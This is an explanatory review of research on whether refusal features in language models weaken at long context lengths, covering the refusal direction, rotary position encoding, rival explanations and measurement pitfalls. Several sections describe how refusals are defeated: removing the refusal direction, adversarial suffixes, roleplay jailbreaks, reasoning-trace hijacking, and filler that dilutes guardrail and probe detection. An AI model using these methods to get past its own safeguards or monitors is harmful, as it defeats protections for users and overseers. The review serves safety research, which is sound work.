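# Refusal features at context lengths beyond safety training

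## How refusal is represented and how models track position

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusal training they document mostly uses texts much shorter than the finished models can accept. Refusal features are patterns in a model's internal activity that mark a request as one to decline and help cause the refusal. It is an open question whether these features weaken at positions beyond those covered in refusal training, and whether training on longer texts fixes any weakening or only moves it to later positions.

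### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has its own vector, typically several thousand numbers long. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer uses it and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

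Part of what a layer adds comes from attention. The model compares a query from each token with keys from the tokens before it, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the earlier tokens into the current one. Many copies of this operation, called attention heads, run in parallel. A small network, the multilayer perceptron, then processes each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only channel between tokens. A harmful sentence on page one can affect an answer that begins after page two hundred only if attention carries information forward, in one step or several.

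The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can accept. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text in general from trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by having it imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), showing it pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and often rewarding it for correct ones (reinforcement learning). Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that uses harmful requests to teach the model to refuse them. After the text of a user's message, a few formatting tokens close the message and open the model's turn. The last of these is the decision token. It is the natural place to look for a choice between refusing and complying, because the first word of the answer depends on the vector there.

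### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for that choice in the residual stream. They ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens after each instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(h over harmful instructions) − mean(h over harmless instructions)

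Here h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. Every layer and every formatting token gives its own candidate r, and they kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a further 32 instructions of each kind. Dividing r by its own length gives a unit vector v, the refusal direction. For any activation h, the refusal component is then

R = h · v

which is the length of the shadow that h casts on the direction, with a sign. A large R means that the activation resembles, along this one axis, the activations of harmful requests.

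A difference of averages might only correlate with refusal, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on it to test whether it causes refusal. They used 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the refusal component from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations of 100 harmless instructions caused refusals. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also reports fewer refusals on removal and more on addition.

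In an experiment more relevant to long contexts, Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction both for the instructions alone and for those with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

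Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. When the adversarial string was present, these heads shifted their attention from the instruction to the string and contributed less to the refusal direction. At least in this model, then, the refusal signal at the decision token depends on a few heads attending to the harmful words. Long filler might also draw attention away from those words. The random string is mild evidence against this, but it was short, and Arditi and colleagues stress that they studied only one model and one suffix.

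The suffix experiment measured cosine similarity, which is R divided by the length of h. If activations grow or shrink over a long text, one measure can fall while the other stays the same. It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" as a functional description and allow that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" instead. A fall in R could therefore mean that the model no longer detects the harm, or that it detects it but doesn't refuse.

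### More than one direction

The single direction is a good first approximation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech and crime to requests that are incomplete or beyond a language model's abilities. The directions differed considerably in Gemma 2 9B. Typical cosine similarities were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to 0.

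Adding any one of the 11 directions, however, had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. For example, one produced remarks about not being human, and another produced moral disapproval.

Removing directions gave more uneven results. In the three models tested (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B), removing the direction for a single kind of refusal usually made the model answer fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts it had refused. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds made it answer 70 to 87% of them. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a long tail of features tied to a topic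 or a style. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of largely the same features.

Other results also suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, found that removing several related directions suppresses refusal more than removing one. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent directions that each mediate refusal, and by Zhang and Sun, who separated a direction that detects harm from one that carries out the refusal.

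Researchers normally compute the refusal direction from short, standalone prompts. If the projection onto that direction falls at token 50,000, the refusal signal may have weakened, or it may have moved to a nearby, related direction, where a single projection misses part of it. Recomputing the direction at the longer length, or checking whether the model still refuses, would help distinguish these possibilities.

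In work that Joad and colleagues cite, Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models, which have had no assistant training, already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. They also reported that refusal directions from the trained assistants work in base models. Safety fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a mechanism that formed during pretraining. If so, the context lengths in a model's pretraining data matter for refusal, as well as those in its safety data.

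### How a model tracks position

The attention operation described above ignores order, so shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the mixture. Developers have to supply the order separately, usually with rotary position embedding (RoPE). The open models Olmo 3 and Apertus use RoPE in every layer, and SmolLM3 uses it in three layers out of four.

RoPE treats each query and key somewhat like a set of clock hands. Before comparing the two, the model turns each hand by an angle proportional to its token's position, and some hands turn faster than others. If both tokens move 1,000 places further along, matching hands turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them doesn't change. The comparison therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are, not on where they are in the text.

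For this reason, "a late position" can mean two different things. A harmful request at the very end of a 100,000-token text is a few dozen tokens from the decision token, just as it would be in a short chat, and refusal training covered every distance between the request and the decision. If the same request is at the start of the same text, a head that links the two directly has to attend across nearly 100,000 tokens, which is an unfamiliar distance for RoPE.

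Architecture also affects whether longer texts introduce token distances that were absent from training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which some layers use sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to a fixed stretch of recent text. Distances in those layers never exceed the window, however long the text, so new distances arise only in the full-attention layers.

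### Three lengths

Whether a position counts as new depends on which stage of training it is compared with. The relevant lengths are the context length in main pretraining, the context length in the later stage that extends the context window, and the length of the longest example in the refusal data (the safety-training length).

Main pretraining uses short sequences because long ones take more compute. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) puts the share of pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer at over 95%. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15.6 trillion of its roughly 16.4 trillion tokens at that length.

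Developers extend the context window afterwards by continuing training on longer documents and slowing the rotations of RoPE, so that larger distances produce angles closer to those the model was already trained on. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that most recipes do this in two stages, on 20 to 800 billion tokens. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) also uses two stages, going from 4,096 tokens to 32k and then 64k. The finished model accepts 128k, twice its longest training length, through YaRN, a method of rescaling RoPE. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) extended the context in four steps, ending at 262,144 tokens.

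| Model | Main pretraining | Longest extension stage | Known limits in post-training | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (July 2025) | 4,096 | 64k | 24k in preference training | 128k |
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | 8,192 | 65,536 | 32,768 in supervised fine-tuning; 8K to 16K in preference training | 65,536 |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | 8,192 | 262,144 | a separate long-context fine-tuning stage; no long documents in preference training or reinforcement learning | 262,144 |

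The limits in the post-training column apply to all the data, and the refusal examples may be far shorter. For example, Ettinger and colleagues drew about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, or 4%, from three safety datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The answers include a reasoning trace, so they are longer than a one-line refusal, but the 32,768-token cap doesn't imply that any of them came near that length.

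The cap is looser still because the trainers pack several examples into one sequence to save computing time, so a short refusal example can sit 30,000 tokens in. But if the model cannot attend from one example to another, the refusal example still contains only short distances between tokens, and RoPE encodes position through those distances.

Fine-tuning on long texts does not necessarily include refusals either. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a commercial model, describes fine-tuning that alternates between 16k-token and 256k-token sequences in a ratio of three to one. The long examples are synthetic questions and answers about passages in long documents. The report covers safety separately.

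Extension data are just as narrow. The natural long documents in Olmo 3's mix are scientific PDFs. Those between 32K and 64K tokens, including the ones with inserted exercises, supplied about 13 billion tokens, roughly 0.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's training data. Apertus 1.5 was trained on tasks such as counting how often a word occurs, putting shuffled sections back in order and finding a planted fact. This teaches a model to find and combine information across long distances, but gives it little or no practice in declining a harmful request far back in the context.

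The order of the training stages also varies. Ettinger and colleagues note that GLM 4.5 had its context extended only after supervised fine-tuning. *Instella* (2025) describes a similar case, in which developers started from an instruction-tuned model with a 4K window, extended it to 64K, trained it on sequences of up to 256K to support a 128K window, and then fine-tuned it again. With that order, the later training is another possible cause of a refusal failure at 100,000 tokens, apart from position. Arditi and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself.

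When a harmful request is at the start of a text and the decision token is at position 50,000, Olmo 3 has to use information from farther back than main pretraining covered. Context extension did cover that distance, so the model has had practice using information from that far back. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both stopped short of it, so whatever they taught about refusing, they taught at shorter range. In SmolLM3, no training stage with a documented length reached position 100,000, so a failure to refuse there could be a general failure to read the text.

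*When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents in long contexts, gives short training sequences as one possible explanation for the unstable refusals it records. But refusal need not be weak at lengths that refusal training didn't cover. Xu and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning improved Apertus 1.5 on long-context evaluations, although neither stage used long documents. Skills learned on short texts can evidently carry over to long ones once context extension has made the model able to use the longer distances. Those evaluations measured how well the model works with long inputs, so they don't show whether refusal carries over too.

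## Rival explanations and the tests that tell them apart

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in a short chat but complies when the same request opens a 50,000-token text. In the long text, the request is much farther from the decision token, more tokens compete for attention, and the model has processed a lot of other material. At least five explanations fit this result, and only two of them are about position.

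### Five explanations

One possible explanation is that the rotary angles are new to the whole model, as happens when the context exceeds its longest training length. This can severely damage the model's predictions. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PoSE*, tested the original LLaMA 7B, which had a 2,048-token window, on long government reports. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 4.74 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) attributes most of the performance loss past the window to unfamiliar position information in the model's activations. A model in this state performs badly in general, so it would fail at other tasks as well as at refusing.

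Alternatively, the model may have seen the angles before, but not during refusal training, as would be the case for Olmo 3 across 50,000 tokens. It would then still summarize and answer questions but fail to refuse. A similar failure occurs within answers. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that refusals in safety data nearly always come in the first few tokens of the answer, and that models tuned on such data struggle to refuse later on. This is only an analogy, because the paper concerns depth within the response, and a model deep in a harmful answer is also conditioned on the harmful text it has just written.

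Dilution can occur even when the distances between tokens are familiar from training. Attention weights sum to one, so added text can reduce the share that goes to the harmful passage. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guardrail models, which label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe texts they caught fell from 76% to 25%. The drop was much smaller when the input was lengthened with repeated unsafe text instead, so the study attributes most of the drop to dilution.

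Interference would happen inside the residual stream, which has a fixed number of dimensions. Researchers commonly suppose that models store more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. A long text could activate more features at the decision token, and their overlaps with the refusal direction would add noise to the refusal component. Later layers would then distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably. This is the most speculative of the five explanations.

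The added text may also matter because of what it means, and a short text can be enough. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that wrapping harmful requests in roleplay instructions reduced average refusal rates from 41–99% to 0–10% across four models and two benchmarks. The way the text is framed matters as well as its subject. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), models received the same eight harmful answers either as earlier turns of the conversation or as third-party documents, and the misalignment of their later behaviour differed by 30 to 32 percentage points between the two conditions.

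### What each explanation predicts

The baseline for each row of the table is a request at the beginning of a long text, except in the first row, where the text is short. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms, not experimental results.

| Manipulation | Angles new to the model | Angles new to refusal training | Dilution | Interference | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber positions to put the request far from the decision token, adding no tokens | Refusal and other skills fail | Refusal fails, other skills hold | No change | No change | No change |
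| Move the request next to the decision token at fixed length | Refusal recovers | Refusal recovers | Little change | Little change | Depends on the text before the request |
| Repeat the harmful text at fixed length | Recovers if a copy is near the decision token | Recovers if a copy is near the decision token | Recovers | Partly recovers | May recover, as more of the text is harmful |
| Change the filler's topic at fixed length | No change | No change | Changes if the new filler draws more or less attention | Worse with more varied filler | Large change |
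| Go past the context window | Sharp failure of all skills | Refusal already failing inside the window | Gradual decline | Gradual decline | No dependence on length as such |

Most of these manipulations change more than one thing. Moving the request changes both its distance from the decision token and what the model has read before reaching it. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that text placed after a request cannot alter the activations at the request itself, so the filler can affect those activations when the request is at the end, but not when it is at the start.

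*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tried a version of this test by splitting harmful objectives into fragments and placing them in four regions of a long context. The share of safe responses from GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, varied little with the region. If distance were the main problem, fragments near the end should have produced more safe responses. However, the model also had to piece the objective together, which is harder than recognizing a plain request.

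Repeating the harmful text has a similar flaw. If the copies are spread throughout the context, one of them is close to the decision token, at a distance that refusal training covered. A recovery in refusal is evidence for dilution only if all the copies stay far from that token.

Changing the filler's topic can confuse the effect of dilution with the effect of content, because some filler draws far more attention than other filler. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a four-digit code in a context and asked small open models to retrieve it. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher up to 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same format as the code filled the same positions, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different value for the same code. A refusal experiment would therefore have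 to measure how much attention the request receives with each kind of filler.

The context-window test depends on knowing the longest distance in training. If that distance is shorter than the advertised window, as in SmolLM3, the angles could become a problem for the whole model well inside the window.

### Position-skipping as a test

Renumbering is the only manipulation in the table that changes token positions without changing the text. The experimenter has to open a gap in the numbering, because RoPE depends only on the distances between tokens. Adding 50,000 to every position number would leave those distances unchanged and have no effect.

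Zhu and colleagues developed a way to do this for training, called positional skip-wise training (PoSE). They cut a 2,048-token example into two chunks at a random point. The first chunk keeps its normal position numbers, and those in the second all go up by the same random amount. To simulate a window of 8,192 tokens, the first 800 tokens might keep positions 0 to 799 while the rest take positions 6,800 to 8,047. Neighbouring tokens within a chunk remain one step apart, but tokens in different chunks are more than 6,000 steps apart. The cut and the skip change with every example, so training eventually covers all distances up to the target.

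Zhu and colleagues combined this with position interpolation, which scales all position numbers down to fit the original range. After 1,000 training steps on 2,048-token texts, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 4.60 on government reports at 16,000 tokens. A model trained on full 16,000-token texts reached 4.59. A model can therefore learn to handle long distances from short texts, at least for next-token prediction. *Long Context Alignment with Short Instructions and Synthesized Positions* (2024) applied the same idea to instruction-following examples and reported gains on a range of long-context tasks.

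A refusal test could skip position numbers in the same way, without any training. An experimenter would take a harmful request of a few dozen tokens and leave a gap of 30,000 position numbers between the request and the decision token. Because this adds no text, it would rule out dilution, interference and new meaning as explanations. If the model stopped refusing but still answered harmless questions across the same gap, the likely cause would be refusal training that covered only short distances. If it failed at both, the rotary angles would probably be new to the whole model.

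As of December 2026, searches of arXiv have turned up no study of a language model that changes only position numbers and measures refusal. The closest study, *SafeRoPE* (2026), randomly perturbed the position numbers of words in explicit prompts to FLUX, an image generator, which then produced much less unsafe content. *SafeRoPE* attributes this to weaker links between the unsafe words. Position numbers can evidently affect safety, but FLUX was failing to depict something, not deciding whether to refuse, so the result doesn't indicate whether the same change would make a chat model refuse more or less.

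Ordinary text also has no missing positions, so the gap itself, rather than the distance, may cause a model's errors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length alone hurts performance, but they hid filler from attention while keeping its position numbers, which creates such a gap. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

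Liu reproduced the MMLU effect in other models but added a control. In the code-retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, whereas leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. The drop was much smaller in a 0.5-billion-parameter model of the same family. So, at least in retrieval, tests that hide the filler can greatly overstate the effect of ordinary length.

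Du and colleagues also put the evidence right next to the question, with up to 30,000 spaces before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral, which distance between evidence and question cannot explain. But spaces are not neutral filler. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% on MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same length of spaces.

A refusal test that uses a gap in position numbers needs a control with neutral text of the same length. If refusal survives the neutral text but not the gap, the failure is an artefact of the numbering. If it fails in both, distance is a plausible cause. If it fails only with the neutral text, the cause is probably dilution, interference or content. A model already trained with such gaps would be a better subject, but the experimenter would have to check that this extra training hadn't weakened refusals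 in short chats.

### Measurement traps

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured the refusal component at the last input token in Qwen3-14B, with reasoning texts of 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The component decreased as the reasoning grew when the request was harmful, but barely changed when it was harmless. A weakening refusal signal would produce this pattern, but so could a signal that had moved to another direction.

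Chowdhury and colleagues show how to tell these apart. They compute the difference between the harmful and harmless averages twice, first without the roleplay text and then with it. Projecting the new difference onto the old one gives a ratio with two factors:

projection ratio = (length of new difference ÷ length of old difference) × cosine of the angle between them

Shrinking lowers the first factor, the length of the difference, and turning lowers the second, its cosine with the old direction. Just before the answer begins, the difference in Llama 3.1 8B kept 29% of its length on one benchmark and had a cosine of 0.47, so it had both shrunk and turned. In Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode on, the difference on another benchmark kept 46% of its length, but its cosine was only 0.08, so a projection onto the old direction would be close to zero. These prompts were roleplays, not long texts, but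 the same calculation works at any length. It doesn't show whether the model can still use what remains of the difference.

Directions can even reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers in an empty context. After a few turns in which the user announced an "opposite day", the non-factual answers projected more strongly onto the factual side. Adding opposite-day examples when fitting the direction didn't prevent later reversals. In a replayed conversation about the model's consciousness, answers on that topic flipped, while answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Content seems to have driven these changes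 more than the number of tokens did.

Trained probes have the same weakness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests generalized poorly to long ones. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over the whole text did better, even without long training examples. Part of the failure therefore came from how the older probes combined their scores, and Gemini's activations still contained the evidence of harm.

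The baseline can also drift. Write an activation at position p as h = m(p) + s, where m(p) is the average activation at that position across many texts and s is the rest. The refusal component is then

R = m(p) · v + s · v

and the first term can change with position even if the request has no effect on it. *Mesa-Extrapolation* (2024) reports that the range of activation values shifts markedly once a text exceeds the effective window. The first token is a special case. In Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that its activation was about 14 times as long as a typical later one. An average over all tokens therefore depends heavily on the first token in a short prompt and hardly at all in a long one.

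Comparing harmful and harmless requests at the same position removes any drift they share. In the Qwen3-14B measurements, the line for harmless requests is flat, so shared drift is unlikely. The spread of the values matters too, because the two classes can overlap more even when their averages are stable. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tracked features other than refusal across conversation turns. The overall size of the projection stayed level, but in two of three models the classes became harder to separate. Interference would produce this pattern, although the study doesn't propose a mechanism.

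Batching prompts can also affect the result, because software often adds dummy tokens to the front of the shorter ones, which shifts their positions. In *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, a personal replication project, refusal directions from padded and unpadded prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.69 at layer 8 but at least 0.98 from layer 15 onward. Padding therefore mattered little in the later layers of this small model, but the prompts were short, and a batch that mixes a 200-token chat with a 50,000-token document needs far more padding. Running prompts one at a time avoids the problem.

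Refusal rates have a different weakness because they mix safety with confusion. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and they acknowledge that this doesn't check whether the answer is coherent. They used a separate classifier to judge whether answers were safe. The distinction between safety and confusion matters more in long contexts. *LongGuard* reports that some guardrail models stopped giving answers in the required format. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model given a simple sum with 25,000 spaces inserted replied that it could not determine the answer. A phrase-matching script could count a reply like that as a refusal, and it would count gibberish in response to a harmful request as a failure to refuse.

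Equal refusal rates do not imply equal harm. Two of the roleplay variants that Chowdhury and colleagues tested had refusal rates of 23.6% and 23.7%, but the models gave harmful help in 50.5% of cases with one and 65.8% with the other. Long-context tests need to count refusals, harmful answers and other responses separately. They also need to include harmless requests at the same context length to show whether the model can still do ordinary work.

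## Theory of rotary position encoding at unseen distances

Two of the five explanations attribute the loss of refusal to rotary angles that were absent either from all of the model's training or only from its refusal training. RoPE's formula determines the angles at every distance, so one can calculate how much of the range a set of refusal examples covers and at what distances to expect a loss of refusal under these explanations.

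### From distance to angle

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced RoPE. It works separately in each attention head, where a query or key is a list of d numbers. RoPE groups these numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For every token further along in the text, the arrow of pair i turns by an extra angle of

θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

radians, where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1 and b is a constant called the base. Pair 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before it by a constant factor.

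Take a query at position m and a key at position n. RoPE turns the query's arrow by mθ_i and the key's by nθ_i. If the angle from the key's arrow to the query's was φ_i before this, it is now φ_i + (m − n)θ_i. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so adding up the pairs gives

score(m, n) = Σ |q_i| |k_i| cos(φ_i + (m − n)θ_i)

The model divides this score by the square root of d and passes the result to the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights. The score depends on the two positions only through their difference. The content of the two tokens determines the lengths and φ_i, and the distance between the tokens determines how far each pair has rotated from φ_i.

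*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) builds on *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) to distinguish heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content. Heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token, mostly use fast pairs. Heads that attend by content mostly use slow pairs, which barely rotate over ordinary distances and so preserve a content match. A head that picks out harmful words wherever they occur would presumably attend by content, so the slow pairs matter most here.

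### A worked example

Llama 3 8B has b = 500,000 and d = 128, which gives each head 64 pairs. Its original window was 8,192 tokens. Without rescaling, pair i makes a full turn every 2π/θ_i tokens.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turn over 8,192 tokens | Turn over 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 1,304 turns | 20,861 turns |
| 34 | 6,695 | 1.2 turns | 19.6 turns |
| 40 | 22,910 | 129° | 5.7 turns |
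| 49 | 145,000 | 20° | 325° |
| 63 | 2.56 million | 1.2° | 18° |

Of the 64 pairs, 29 do not complete a turn within 8,192 tokens, and 15 do not complete one within 131,072.

Suppose the refusal data stop at 8,192 tokens and a harmful request is 131,072 tokens before the decision token. Refusal training has covered every angle for the 35 fastest pairs. For the 15 slowest, the angle at this distance is certainly outside the range covered in training. The 14 pairs in between have completed at least one rotation at this distance, so some of them may be at an angle that training covered.

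The slowest pair is of little concern. At 18 degrees its cosine is still 0.95, so a perfect content match keeps nearly all of its contribution to the attention score. But pair 49 reaches half a turn at about 72,500 tokens, where a match that raised the score in a short chat lowers it by the same amount.

Typical refusal examples are probably far shorter than 8,192 tokens. In examples of 500 tokens, 42 of the 64 dimension pairs would not complete a full rotation.

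These counts describe what refusal data don't cover. A model may still refuse correctly in those cases, because heads that learned to work at long distances during context extension may also support refusal.

### Why models fail past their trained range

RoPE's formula allows attention scores to become very large at unseen distances, even though a cosine never exceeds 1. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) explain that the score is a sum of terms, which training constrains only at the distances it covers. Large terms can cancel one another at those distances but not at longer ones. To illustrate this, they fitted a curve of RoPE's form, with LLaMA 7B's head size, to random values at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. The values did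 not come from a trained model, so the exercise does not show that real attention heads produce scores this large.

Chen and colleagues also describe a failure that is relevant to where a harmful request is placed. A model with a 2,048-token window cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900, only 100 tokens away. This is probably because attention weights sum to one, so a very large score for a token 2,500 positions away can take weight away from nearby evidence.

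*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence from models that learn their own turning rates. One slow pair, which needs about 2.2 times the training length for a full turn, came to carry most of the positional signal. This pair lowers the scores of distant tokens within the training length but starts to raise them beyond it. When the distances were compressed for that pair alone, perplexity no longer exploded.

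Ordinary RoPE models have no single dominant pair, but the same change of sign can affect them. *Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cosines and sines of the slowest-rotating pairs become negative only at distances greater than those seen in training.

Models vary widely in how abruptly they fail. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) reports scores on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-context tasks such as retrieval and variable tracking. Llama 3 8B, the model in the worked example, scored 0 at 64K tokens. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a 256K window scored 74.7 at 256K, 67.2 at 512K and 26.8 at one million. A gradual decline past the context window therefore doesn't rule out rotary angles as the cause, even though the textbook sign of that cause is a sharp failure.

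### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues' solution is position interpolation, the scaling method that Zhu and colleagues combined with PoSE. To extend a context window from L to L′ tokens, it replaces each position m with mL/L′. The theoretical bound on attention scores is about 600 times smaller with interpolation than without it. On a corpus of books, LLaMA 7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens fell from over 1,000 to under 20 with no further training, and to 6.95 after 1,000 training steps.

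Fine-tuning on long texts without interpolation expanded the effective context window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps. If the rotation angles at these distances are new to the whole model, adding long refusal examples is unlikely to help much until the model's context window has been extended.

Interpolation also compresses short distances. In a 16-fold extension, a request 50 tokens before the decision token gets the rotation angles that previously corresponded to a distance of about 3 tokens. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) argue that this blurs the order of nearby tokens, and report that earlier models fine-tuned with interpolation began to degrade at about an eightfold extension.

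YaRN therefore treats each pair according to its speed, measured by the number of turns it completes within the original window. For the Llama family, Peng and colleagues recommend leaving a pair unchanged if it completes more than 32 turns, interpolating it fully if it completes less than one, and blending the two treatments in between. In the worked example with a 16-fold extension, this leaves 19 pairs unchanged, blends 16 and fully interpolates 29.

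YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.63 for a 16-fold extension, which sharpens attention and works against dilution. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 models for 400 steps on 64K-token texts, then for 200 more steps to produce the longest version, which has a 128K-token context.

The order of refusal training and context extension matters. Suppose developers teach refusal on examples of up to 500 tokens and then extend the model's context window 16-fold. In the fully interpolated pairs, a distance of 8,000 tokens then produces the same angles that 500 tokens produced during refusal training, so the range of distances with familiar angles also grows 16-fold.

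If developers extend the context window first and teach refusal afterwards, the familiar range ends at 500 tokens. Each example also covers less of the circle, because the slow pairs now turn more slowly. In the worked example, with refusal data of up to 8,192 tokens, the number of pairs that do not complete a turn rises from 29 to 37. The rotary encoding is therefore a reason to teach refusal before extension. But later training can also erode refusals, so that order may not be better in practice.

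### What scaling does to content matching

A model can keep low perplexity after a context extension and still be unable to use a distant request. Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN without training on long texts and tested models at up to twice their original length. Perplexity stayed level, but the models could not retrieve information placed far from the question. They behaved much as if the text had been truncated to the original window.

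Gelberg and colleagues argue that no rescaling can avoid this. To keep the slow pairs within their trained range, a method must compress them by at least the extension factor. But content heads depend on these pairs, and compression changes the pairs' angles most at long distances. In one content head of Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN substantially shifted the last token's attention among the tokens around the planted fact.

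An attention link from the decision token to a harmful sentence far back would have the same form. A model in this state could write fluently about a long document while its refusal heads failed to attend to a harmful request at the top. After rescaling, developers normally train on long texts, which can help the content heads readjust. This training includes few or no examples of refusal, so it improves refusal only if refusal uses the same heads.

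### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Gelberg and colleagues' solution, DroPE, removes the rotation altogether. A model trains with RoPE for most of pretraining, then trains briefly without it at the original length to recover its performance. In a test where half-billion-parameter models had to retrieve one planted item among several at twice their training length, the DroPE version succeeded in 41.6% of trials and the YaRN version in 0.5%. The gain was smaller in Llama 2 7B, where DroPE averaged 26.1 on three long-context tasks and YaRN averaged 19.1.

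Without rotation, the model can't encounter a new rotation angle between the decision token and a request. A safety team would still have to check whether refusals learned with RoPE still work after it is removed, which those tests did not cover.

Jet-Long (Tang et al.) leaves the model's weights unchanged and encodes near and far tokens differently. For tokens up to 2,048 apart, it uses standard RoPE. For tokens farther apart, it divides the position numbers by the smallest whole number that fits the text into the original window, then rounds down. For Llama 3 8B at 131,072 tokens, that number is 16, so each block of 16 tokens shares a position, and a request 100,000 tokens back is encoded as about 6,250 tokens back.

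Without extra training, Llama 3 8B scored 43.9 on RULER at 128K with Jet-Long and 12.2 with YaRN. When Tang and colleagues removed the protected zone, which keeps angles exact at short range, from two Qwen3 models, scores fell below 5. These exact angles are evidently essential, at least for Jet-Long. Processing a harmful request at the end of a long text would also rely on them.

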